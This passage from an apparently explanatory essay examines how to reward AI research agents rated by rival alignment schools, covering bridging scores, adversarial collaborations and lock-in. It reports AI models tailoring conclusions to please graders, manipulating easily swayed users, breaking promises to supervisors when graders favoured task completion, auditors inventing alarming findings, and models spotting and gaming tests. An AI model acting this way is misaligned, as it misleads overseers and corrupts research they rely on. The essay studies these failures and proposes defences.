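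Raters could also misrepresent their school. If the developer infers schools from ratings, an empirical researcher could rate like a theorist for a while and then approve an empirical paper. The algorithm would then wrongly count that approval as support from a theorist.

### What rival schools might both endorse

Nobody appears to have used a bridging score to rate research or to train a research agent. The evidence for bridging scores comes from short notes, which a reader can often check in minutes by following a link, whereas a paper on alignment takes much longer to judge.

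Sound experiments and shared tools would probably win endorsement from rival schools. A theorist who thinks a deception benchmark is irrelevant may still agree that an experiment on it was sound, and both schools can use a well-made dataset or a program for inspecting a model's internals. Negative results could also win wide approval because they save everyone time, although a school may resist a finding that its own favourite method has failed.

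Results would also depend on how many papers each rater approved. Suppose each rater in the example pool approves their top two. Everyone then approves the mixed paper, and only one school approves each of the others. If raters approve their top three, everyone also approves the circuit study, which ties with the mixed paper. In both cases, only the theorists approve the theorem paper.

The theorem might nevertheless be the most important of the four. A bridging score doesn't distinguish a paper that empirical researchers reject for a good reason from one they reject because they can't follow the proof. It would also discourage an agent from showing that one school's basic assumptions are wrong, since that school would likely reject the paper. This is a serious drawback in a young field, where at least one school is probably badly mistaken.

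A related risk is that research agents become bland. Li and colleagues expect that an AI writer trained only to maximise the score would settle into an "optimally inoffensive" style. A research agent could do the same by leaving out any claim that one school disputes. It might report that a method reduced deception on a benchmark but omit its argument that the method will work on stronger models, because theorists would reject it. Blandness does little harm in a two-sentence correction, but the disputed argument may be the main reason to read a research paper. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding originality, but someone would then have to judge which original ideas are valuable.

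### When both schools are wrong

People who usually disagree can still share a mistake. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice against a minority group, common on both the left and the right. A bridging score would reward content that appealed to that prejudice. Ovadya and Thorburn also warn that bridging may be the wrong goal where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding, as it does in research.

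A second school's approval is stronger evidence that a paper is sound when the two schools make different mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's papers are sound, and each school approves 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the flawed ones. A paper that one school approves has an 80% chance of being sound. If the second school also approves it, the chance rises to 94% if the schools' mistakes are independent, but stays at 80% if they always make the same mistakes.

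### Using the score only to check soundness

A developer could limit the damage by using the bridging score only to check soundness, and each school's own reward model to score importance. A theorem would then earn its full reward from the theorists' model as long as the other schools found no error in it, even if they considered it useless.

Given the figures above, and assuming the schools make mistakes independently, requiring both to call a paper sound would let through 64% of the sound papers and 4% of the flawed ones, compared with 80% and 20% for one school alone. Requiring both is a good choice if a flawed paper could mislead a safety decision, but a poor one for early ideas that nobody will act on yet.

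The check works only if raters judge soundness separately from importance. Community Notes partly addresses this by letting raters choose tags to explain their ratings, such as "incorrect" or "note not needed". A developer could require anyone who calls a paper unsound to identify the error, and ignore rejections based only on the view that the topic doesn't matter.

Raters should also be able to abstain when they can't judge a paper. If empirical researchers abstain on a difficult proof, having a second school adds no protection. A proof checker could confirm in their place that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but people would still have to judge whether those assumptions hold for real AI systems.

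## Tests designed jointly by rival schools

A bridging score identifies work that rival schools already agree on, but it can't settle their disagreements. To settle those, the schools could design a test together. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers from rival camps agree on a method, write down beforehand what each side expects to find, and publish the result whatever it is. A neutral party, often called an arbiter, settles arguments about the design and controls the data.

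In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published a protocol that Kahneman had drafted and all three had revised after trying it. They thought the method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) four months later credited Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with a similar project from 1988.

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a puzzle in which a short description makes a woman called Linda sound like a feminist. When separate groups estimate how many of 100 such women fit a label, the average for "bank tellers and active feminists" is higher than the average for "bank tellers", even though there cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Hertwig thought some people read "and" as "or", so clearer wording would remove the error. Kahneman predicted it would remain.

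In the first experiment the error remained, with estimates of 40 for the clearer wording and 25 for bank tellers. Each man then got one more experiment. Hertwig removed an unrelated question about schoolteachers, and the error disappeared (22 against 21). Kahneman added five unrelated questions, and it returned (23 against 14). None of the three had expected this pattern, and the two men still disagreed about its cause. Mellers and colleagues nevertheless considered the project a success, because both sides had learned the limits of their claims.

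That outcome seems to be typical. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said somebody's beliefs had changed, a quarter said nobody's had, and most of the rest gave complicated answers. Nobody said the results favoured the other side. Most found the work harder but better than an ordinary project, and 27 said they would do it again. The survey reached nobody who had abandoned a collaboration, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

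### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium, a group of neuroscientists with no stake in either side, ran a much larger test with supporters of two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself. The theory's supporters think this network is mostly at the back of the cortex.

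*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results of one such test. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on the predictions, what would count as failure and how to interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in 34 epilepsy patients, implanted electrodes.

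| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The front as well as the back | Mainly the back | Both areas revealed whether it was a face or an object, but the front showed little about which way it faced |
| What happens while the image stays in view? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it goes | Steady activity at the back | The front had a burst at the start but not at the end, and a few sites at the back stayed active |
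| Which areas synchronise? | The front with areas that recognise objects, briefly | Areas at the back with each other, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither prediction |

The worst result for workspace theory was the missing second burst of activity. None of 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of bursts, although the images produced strong responses there when they appeared and clear responses elsewhere in the brain when they disappeared. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of steady synchrony at the back of the brain. That failure is less certain because few of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to the prediction.

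Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results corroborated their overall claim about the back of the cortex, but accepted that their third prediction had failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters published their own interpretation of the data. The consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

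The test did not calm the wider dispute either. In September 2023, a few months after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls the episode a particularly low point. Most researchers in the field had not agreed to the test's protocol, so they were not bound by it.

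The two camps are still working together, however. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out another round of tests, in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include supporters of both theories. Researchers can record from individual neurons in animal studies, which they could not do in the human study.

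### A search for questions that would change minds about AI risk

The closest project to a joint test on AI safety looked for evidence that would change people's minds but did not run an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it. It brought together 11 people sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term predictions. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

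Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions explained little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the real-world policy response to AI.

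Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and concerned participants would be reassured if it was no. But on average the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair's forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

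The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Many advances in AI capabilities would have changed few minds. The groups agreed more about the distant future. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing severe harm within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which no experiment in 2023 could have settled.

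Alignment schools may be easier to test against each other, because they disagree about methods that researchers can already try. Nobody appears to have published a full joint test between them. *Research agenda interpretive debate* comes close, with a debate procedure for questions such as whether a model is scheming, and human researchers have carried out one round of it by hand. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that several teams should try to break every safety claim, and that this work should be rewarded at least as much as original discoveries.

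### Turning a joint test into a reward

Interpretability researchers expect evidence from inside a model to stay reliable for longer than behavioural tests, while many empirical researchers expect behavioural tests to stay reliable just as long. To get opposed predictions from the two schools, a neutral team could take 200 copies of a small model and 200 of a large one, and train half of each set to pursue a hidden goal. One group of auditors would question the models, another would examine their internal activity, and both would say which models had the hidden goal. Each school would forecast how the second group's lead in accuracy changes between the small models and the large ones.

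| Change in the internal auditors' lead | Empirical forecast | Interpretability forecast | School it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by at least 15 points | 20% | 60% | Interpretability |
| Stays the same or shrinks | 60% | 20% | Empirical |
| Grows by less than 15 points | 20% | 20% | Neither |

Someone who trusted the schools equally before the test should favour one of them by 75% to 25% after either of the first two results. The expected information from a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it. An even choice between two schools has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a 75–25 split has 0.81 bits. The first two results have a combined chance of 80%, so

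expected information = 1 − (0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.15 bits

If one school had instead put the chance of a "yes" result at 55% and the other at 45%, the test would supply only about 0.007 bits of information. A developer could reward a research agent for proposing tests with high expected information and for running them exactly as agreed. The reward would not depend on which school the result supported, so the agent would have no reason to favour either.

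Raters from each school would judge only how fairly the test presents their own view, since they know that view best. The developer could multiply the test's expected information by the lower of the two schools' fairness scores. With fairness scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the test above would get 0.06. A less informative test, expected to yield 0.10 bits, would get 0.08 with fairness scores of 0.9 and 0.8.

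This reward has three weaknesses. Schools could exaggerate their forecasts to make a favourite test look informative, although scoring the forecasts afterwards would discourage that. A school that expected to lose could call every test unfair, so raters should have to say how they would restate their view, and an arbiter should judge whether the complaint is reasonable. A test can also be informative about a dispute that hardly matters, so someone still has to choose which disputes to test.

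AI agents have taken the rival sides in simulations of this process. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) assigned agents to defend three theories of how people sort things into categories. The agents proposed experiments, and the system ran the one expected to yield the most information. A computer model of one theory generated the results, so the researchers knew which theory was correct.

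Without noise, the system always identified the correct theory. When more than 10% of the simulated answers were random, it could no longer recognise one of the three theories, possibly because the AI was worse at writing models of it. Chandramouli and colleagues had no human participants, but their result suggests that alignment theorists could lose a seemingly neutral test if the research agent is better at building experiments than at formalising their ideas.

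### Claims about systems nobody has built

Many of the deepest disputes in alignment are about AI systems more capable than people. *Disagreements about Alignment* points out that rival theories usually converge because experiments eliminate the bad ones, but experiments can't do this if the theories differ only about systems that don't exist yet. Researchers also disagree about how much today's systems reveal about later ones, so an optimist might treat success on current models as nearly decisive while a pessimist might think it shows nothing.

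The audit of hidden goals avoids part of this problem by testing a trend. Someone who says that behavioural tests will fail on superhuman systems should usually expect the tests to weaken somewhat before systems reach that level. If a school expects a sudden failure with no earlier signs, the audit can't test its claim, but the school will at least have had to state that expectation.

Rival schools could also collaborate on the argument itself. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) gives a template in which one side defends a theory and the other raises objections. The project succeeds if it produces substantial new insights, such as a revised theory or new arguments in its defence. This format would suit a theorem about agency better than an experiment would. But raters would have to judge whether the insights were substantial, so the developer would again rely on the kind of rating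 that joint tests were supposed to replace.

### How a theory survives a failed prediction

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work, and a scientist can blame any of these when the prediction fails. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory's core this way, as long as their revisions led to successful new predictions. Consciousness researchers could easily protect their theories like this, because Ferrante and colleagues could test only each theory's claims about where consciousness occurs in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core.

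Alignment researchers would have similar excuses. If the internal auditors did badly, interpretability researchers could say that their tools were immature or that the hidden goals were unlike real ones. Each school should list in advance the excuses it would accept, and the neutral team should check as many as it can. In the Cogitate study, responses elsewhere in the brain to the end of the stimulus made it hard to blame the missing burst on weak instruments.

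A failed prediction can count against a theory even if faulty assumptions might explain the failure. Suppose a prediction has an 80% chance of coming true if the theory is right, with the other 20% allowing for faulty assumptions, and a 30% chance if the theory is wrong. A failure should lower someone's confidence in the theory from 50% to 22%. If the assumptions are so doubtful that the 80% drops to 50%, confidence should fall only to 42%, and the developer should probably look for a better test.

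### Whether the disputes are worth settling

Joint tests are slow. The Cogitate consortium published its protocol in February 2023 and its full results in April 2025, and two years is a long time in AI. Isch and colleagues also found that participants spent a lot of effort agreeing on methods before they could start, and alignment researchers have little time to spare.

Much of the delay came from work that AI can speed up. In Mellers, Yuan and colleagues' *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, language models sorted the rival claims in a psychology dispute and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused the convergence or saved time. Still, alignment experiments on small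 models can be finished in days. Once the schools have agreed on a design, agents could repeat the experiment on every new model without the schools having to negotiate again.

Settling an old dispute can help the developer, because it has to decide which research to fund and can act on an agreed result even if the losing school does not. Some people in alignment doubt that old disputes are worth settling, because debates rarely change participants' minds. The record of past collaborations largely supports them on that point.

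A result's value depends on how reliable the test is. In the earlier example of agendas A and B, with a 60% chance that A was right and a 30% chance that B was, the best split of the budget succeeded 71% of the time. A perfect test would let the developer put the whole budget into the right agenda and succeed 86% of the time, so it would be worth nearly half the budget. A test that picked the right agenda only 75% of the time would raise the chance of success to 74% and be worth just under a tenth of the budget.

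## AI research agents that tailor their work to the rater's school

The methods for combining ratings described so far mostly assume that every rater judges the same paper. A research agent that can guess who will rate its work could instead write one version for theorists and another for empirical researchers. Every school's ratings would then rise, even if the research got no better.

Suppose an agent finds that a training method lowers a small model's rate of deception from 30% to 10% but does nothing for a larger model. It could tailor the paper in three increasingly serious ways:

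| What changes | Version for empirical raters | Version for theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Describes deception by how the benchmark scores it | Describes deception as a gap between what a model believes and what it asserts |
| Emphasis | Opens with the fall from 30% to 10% | Opens with the failure on the larger model |
| Conclusion | The method will probably work on larger models after some tuning | The method won't work on larger models |

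Explaining the same result in the reader's own terms can make the rating more informative, because a theorist who can't follow a paper will give it a rating that is mostly noise. A change of emphasis is harder to judge. Both versions contain the same facts, but a hurried empirical rater may stop reading before the failure on the larger model.

Changing the conclusion to suit the rater defeats the purpose of the rating. In the earlier example, a school approved 80% of sound papers and 20% of flawed ones, so its approval raised the chance that a paper was sound from 50% to 80%. But if the agent always gives the school a conclusion the school already believes, the school might approve 80% of the flawed papers too, and its approval would leave the chance at 50%. Approval from a second school wouldn't help, because that school would have approved a different claim.

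### What tailoring earns

In the example pool, suppose a fixed text has a 90% chance of approval from each empirical rater, 50% from each interpretability researcher and 10% from each theorist. Its average approval is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62

If the agent writes a separate version for each school, and these have a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of approval, the average is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.83

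The experiment, the data and the code are the same in both cases. If the agent starts out tailoring half its papers and the drift penalty β is 0.1, it ends up tailoring 89% of them. A bridging score would make the problem worse, because the product of the three schools' approval rates rises from 0.045 to 0.50. Each school would have read a different paper, but the developer would think the agent had found common ground.

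Some raters seem to reward tailored work. Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated AI-written ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel, when the ideas resembled their own. The higher ratings may be partly justified, since scientists presumably work on plausible ideas. But an agent could raise its score for probable truth by imitating its rater.

### How an agent could guess the school

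Tailoring pays only if the agent can tell who will read the paper. It could have several clues:

- The prompt may name the rater, or the rater may have written it.
- Earlier comments from the same rater may still be in the agent's context.
- The topic reveals the school if the developer sends theorems to theorists.
- A rubric that asks for "measured improvement" suggests a different reader from one that asks for "conceptual clarity".
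- If the reward model takes the rater's school as input, the developer may have put the same label in the agent's prompt.

Even a weak clue about the rater's school can be enough to justify switching texts. Suppose the theory version has a 30% chance of approval from an empirical rater. Switching to it from the fixed text raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points if the rater is a theorist and lowers it by 60 if the rater is empirical. Leaving the interpretability researchers aside, the agent should switch whenever the rater is more likely to be a theorist. The pool has five empirical raters and two theorists, so a clue only has to be more than 2.5 times as common in theorists' requests as in empirical raters' requests. The word "agency" might well be that much more common.

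Guessing the school is easier than knowing what its members will like. Bao and colleagues asked three AI models to score ideas as scientists would, and no model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' own. Describing the individual scientist to the model helped only slightly. But those models are now old, and a reward model trained on the scientists' ratings did much better. An agent trained against the ratings would probably also learn more about what raters like than one that only reads a description of them.

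An agent with no clues about a rater's school has to write one text for all raters. In the example pool, it could hedge its claims, for instance by writing that the method "may extend to larger models under suitable conditions", which few people would dispute. It could hedge until the three approval rates are 80%, 60% and 35%, which average 0.65 across the pool, compared with 0.62 for the original text. In a pool of seven empirical raters, two interpretability researchers and one theorist, the original text averages 0.74 and the hedged one 0.72, so the agent does best by writing for the empirical school.

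### How training spreads a habit nobody asked for

A developer doesn't have to reward tailoring deliberately for it to spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training changes a model's traits according to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that can be read off the prompt and the output, the equation is

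change in the trait's average level = covariance of the trait with ω

where ω is an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose an agent tailors 10% of its papers, and one step multiplies the probability of each tailored paper by 1.09 and of every other paper by 0.99. The covariance is 0.009, so the agent now tailors 10.9% of its papers. Thousands of such steps can turn a rare habit into a universal one.

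The equation also implies that selection can't spread a trait that never appears in any output. This gives little protection against tailoring, because language models can already write for different audiences.

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. They then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

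The model had learned to agree with people because agreeing often led to the right answer. A stronger model that could do the arithmetic would have had less reason to rely on hints. But fuzzy research questions may be as hard for a research agent as arithmetic was for this model, and a rater's opinion predicts that rater's approval much better than a hint predicts the correct answer to a sum.

### Evidence that models please their graders

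Language models agree with their users too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies of users, followed by disputed questions about philosophy and natural language processing research. The largest models gave the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

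The closest early parallel to tailoring by school is an experiment that Marcus Williams and colleagues published in 2024. They trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. This would barely have changed an average score over all users.

More recently, researchers have tested whether models act on beliefs about the grader itself, meaning whatever scores their output. This is hard to tell by watching, because a model aimed at pleasing its grader and a model aimed at doing the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of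 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

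| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader's perceived preferences. The 14 coding tests involved harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across these tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

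This may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a single attempt, made during a training course, but it suggests that the details of a model's training matter.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, says that current models are fairly consistently "reward-seeking", meaning that they reason about what would score well and act on it. Meinke distinguishes this from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, perhaps without knowing that it is being scored. A research agent might tailor its papers out of habit, for example by adding definitions whenever a prompt mentions agency. Or it might work out who the reader is and what they want, in which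 case it could also tailor papers for a school that was never in the rater pool.

Recruiting raters from many schools could encourage this more flexible kind of tailoring, because working out what the current rater wants succeeds with both empirical raters and theorists, while a habit that pleases empirical raters fails with theorists. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at the start. Three schools of raters add little variety compared with thousands of coding problems, so the effect may be small. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help a developer find out how large the effect is.

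### An AI auditor that invented its findings

The nearest evidence from alignment research comes from automated audits, in which one AI model looks for faults in another. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors with two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One reward was higher for more concerning findings, and the other depended on a hidden behaviour the researchers had planted in the target model. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established.

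This is the most serious kind of tailoring, although the auditors were aiming to score well under one fixed system and didn't have to guess a rater's school. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, to keep the auditors from raising too many false alarms. When half the training used such targets, an auditor based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never raised a false alarm and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

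A developer could do something similar for rival schools by training the agent partly on questions with known answers, including some where the empirical school's favourite conclusion is false and some where the theorists' favourite is false. If the developer scored these questions against the known answers instead of by the raters' approval, an agent that always flattered its rater would lose reward on them.

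### Hiding the rater from the agent

No published study appears to have tested whether a research agent changes a paper's conclusions to suit a rater's school, or whether any remedy stops it. The most obvious remedy to try is blinding the agent to who its raters are. The developer would remove raters' names, schools and past comments from everything the agent sees, and have one person write all the prompts and rubrics in a neutral style.

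It is hard to hide a rater's school from the agent completely. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues that a human reviewer would not think to check. A theorist's phrasing of a question might reveal their school even without a name attached. The topic is even harder to hide, because the agent has to know what it is working on.

Assigning the rater at random after the agent has finished makes such clues useless, because a prompt about agency no longer makes a theorist more likely to read the paper. If the theory version has a 40% chance of approval from interpretability researchers, it would earn an average of 0.41, well below the fixed text's 0.62. But random assignment sends many proofs to people who can't check them, and Li's study of grant review found that reviewers close to a topic were better at recognising good work on it.

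A developer could instead send the same text to every school. In the example pool, this takes at least three human ratings per paper, but per-school reward models can score the same text with almost no extra compute. The developer would have to keep each school's weight the same for every paper, because if the weights changed with the topic, the agent could infer from the topic whose opinion counted most. The agent would still have a reason to hedge or to write for the largest school.

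All three remedies also prevent the useful kind of tailoring, where the agent explains a result in terms the reader understands. To keep it, the developer could have the agent first state its claims in one shared text, which every school rates, and then write each school a guide to that text, which doesn't count toward the agent's reward. Someone would have to check that the guides make the same claims as the shared text.

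### Comparing what the agent tells different readers

Developers can check for tailoring directly with a consistency test. They give the agent the same data several times, changing only an invented description of the reader, and ask for a definite conclusion, such as the probability that a method will work on a larger model. If the agent answers 70% for an empirical reader and 20% for a theorist, it is changing its conclusions based on the reader.

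Some variation is chance. If the agent's answers to the same reader vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 runs for each reader would give a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between two readers' average answers. A shift of 10 points would be easy to detect. The test should compare only conclusions, since different wording may help each reader understand the work.

However, an agent might recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues put their claims about graders into training documents partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a trap. They give examples of models that chose the user's preference because they thought the test would reward it. Similarly, a research agent could give consistent answers whenever a prompt described a theorist too neatly. The developer could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by training one copy of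 the agent to believe that theorists grade its work and another to believe that empirical researchers do, then comparing the copies' conclusions on ordinary requests.

Reading the agent's reasoning would catch only some cases of tailoring. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

If the developer penalises inconsistent conclusions during training, the agent could give every reader the same conclusions but tailor the emphasis. It could also pass every test by telling all readers what the largest school believes. General training against sycophancy might help a little. Sycophancy was one of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced, though their benchmarks did not involve research papers.

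### Rating the evidence before the prose

Raters could also score an agent's data and code before they read its paper. The agent would submit its results in a standard form, listing every experiment it ran, and raters would score the strength of the evidence. They would then read the paper and score how well its conclusions followed from that evidence. An agent could no longer hide the failure on the larger model by mentioning it late, and the developer could investigate papers whose two scores differed widely.

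The agent can still tailor its choice of experiments. If it expects an empirical rater, it might never test the larger model, so there would be no failure to report on the standard form. The developer could prevent this by having the agent commit to a list of experiments before it learns anything about the rater. This would help less with theory papers, where much of the evidence is the argument itself, which raters can't score separately from the prose.

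## How one school can become entrenched

A research agent that flatters its raters can do damage in a single round of training. Over several rounds, the agent's papers enter the literature, and the future raters and AI models that learn from them score the next agent's papers. A school with a modest lead could gain from every round until it reaches lock-in, where its dominance sustains itself and is hard to reverse.

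The loop has four links:

1. Papers that raters reward fill the literature.
2. Newcomers learn from that literature, and some of them become raters.
3. AI models train on it too, and some of them serve as graders.
4. Research agents propose the metrics for later work.

Nobody has observed the whole loop in alignment research. The evidence covers one link at a time and comes mostly from other fields.

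### A toy model of the loop

Suppose a field has only two schools, and 60% of the raters belong to the larger one. If each school's influence on the next round is proportional to its share, the larger school stays at 60%. But selection might favour the larger school, for instance by this invented rule:

next share = share² / sum of all schools' squared shares

The larger school's share then rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and keeps growing. A school that started with only 51% would pass 99% after seven rounds. In the example pool of ten raters, the theorists' share would fall from 20% to 11% and then to 2%.

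| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% on average |
| Squared shares | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | Over 99% | 100% |
| Squared shares, with 20% of seats guaranteed to each school | 60% | 62% | 63% | 65% | 66% | 72% |

The squaring rule squares the odds between the two schools. A weaker rule that raised the odds to the power 1.1 would add only 1 percentage point to the larger school's share in the first round, but that share would still reach 94% after 20 rounds. Any power above 1 gives the larger school more than its share in each round, until it is the only school left. Any power below 1 gives it less than its share and brings the schools back to equal size.

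Training can do this. An agent trained on a pool of raters split 60 to 40 writes the majority's kind of paper with odds of (6/4)^(1/β), where β is the drift penalty. If the next pool of raters splits in the same proportions as the agent's papers, 1/β is the power in the toy model, so a β of 0.5 gives the squaring rule and a β of 1 gives proportional influence.

This assumes the developer returns to a neutral starting model each round. If the developer instead trains each agent from the previous one, the tilt grows each round even when the raters never change. With β at 1 and the pool fixed at 60 to 40, the agent writes the majority's kind of paper 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five.

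Proportional influence isn't entirely safe either. If a developer draws ten new raters at random each round, with each school's odds set by its share of the last pool, the shares will drift by chance. On average, one school will fill the whole pool after about a dozen rounds, with a 40% chance that it is the one that started smaller.

Guaranteeing each school a minimum share of the seats prevents either from taking all of them. In the table, each school gets 20% of the seats outright and the squaring rule divides the rest. If the minimum were 10%, the larger school would settle at 89% of the seats. If it were 25% or more, the schools would return to equal size, regardless of which had the better ideas.

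### What the literature does to newcomers

The first link is fairly well supported. In 2021, Chu and Evans reported that when a field publishes more papers in a year, citations concentrate further on the papers that are already most cited. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) describes a similar mechanism, in which papers that keep affirming established ideas entrench a field's core assumptions, but calls claims of stagnation across whole disciplines highly speculative. Research agents could strengthen this effect because they can produce far more papers than people. A school that supplies many near-copies of its papers might gain further under a pooled reward.

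In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), the largest study of AI's effect on the direction of science, Hao, Xu and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. The AI papers' topics were 4.63% less spread out. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with each other. Topics with plenty of data attracted the most AI work, while funding priority made almost no difference.

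The 4.63% contraction is small, and the study can't show that AI caused it. The study also leaves out computer science, and most of the AI it covers is older machine learning. AI doesn't have to narrow research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. The two results are compatible if researchers choose topics that have data, since AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. A developer could similarly have agents build datasets and tools for neglected alignment agendas.

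Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the classic account of how training can entrench a school. Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of model solutions that students learn by working through them. Textbooks present the field's history as steady progress toward the current view, so students rarely meet the alternatives, and they later judge rival ideas by the standards they were taught.

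Careers can reinforce this training. Hao and colleagues found that junior scientists who used AI could expect to begin leading projects after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who did not. People who adopt a favoured method may therefore sooner become senior enough to judge others, though more ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides the best evidence that a dominant group can keep good ideas out. It examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. After each death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the eminent scientists had controlled grants or journals,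 so outsiders had probably stayed away mainly out of reluctance to challenge the leader of a close-knit field.

The study shows that a school's dominance can last longer than it is useful, but that it does end. Unlike a researcher, who eventually retires, a reward model will keep applying its raters' tastes until somebody replaces it.
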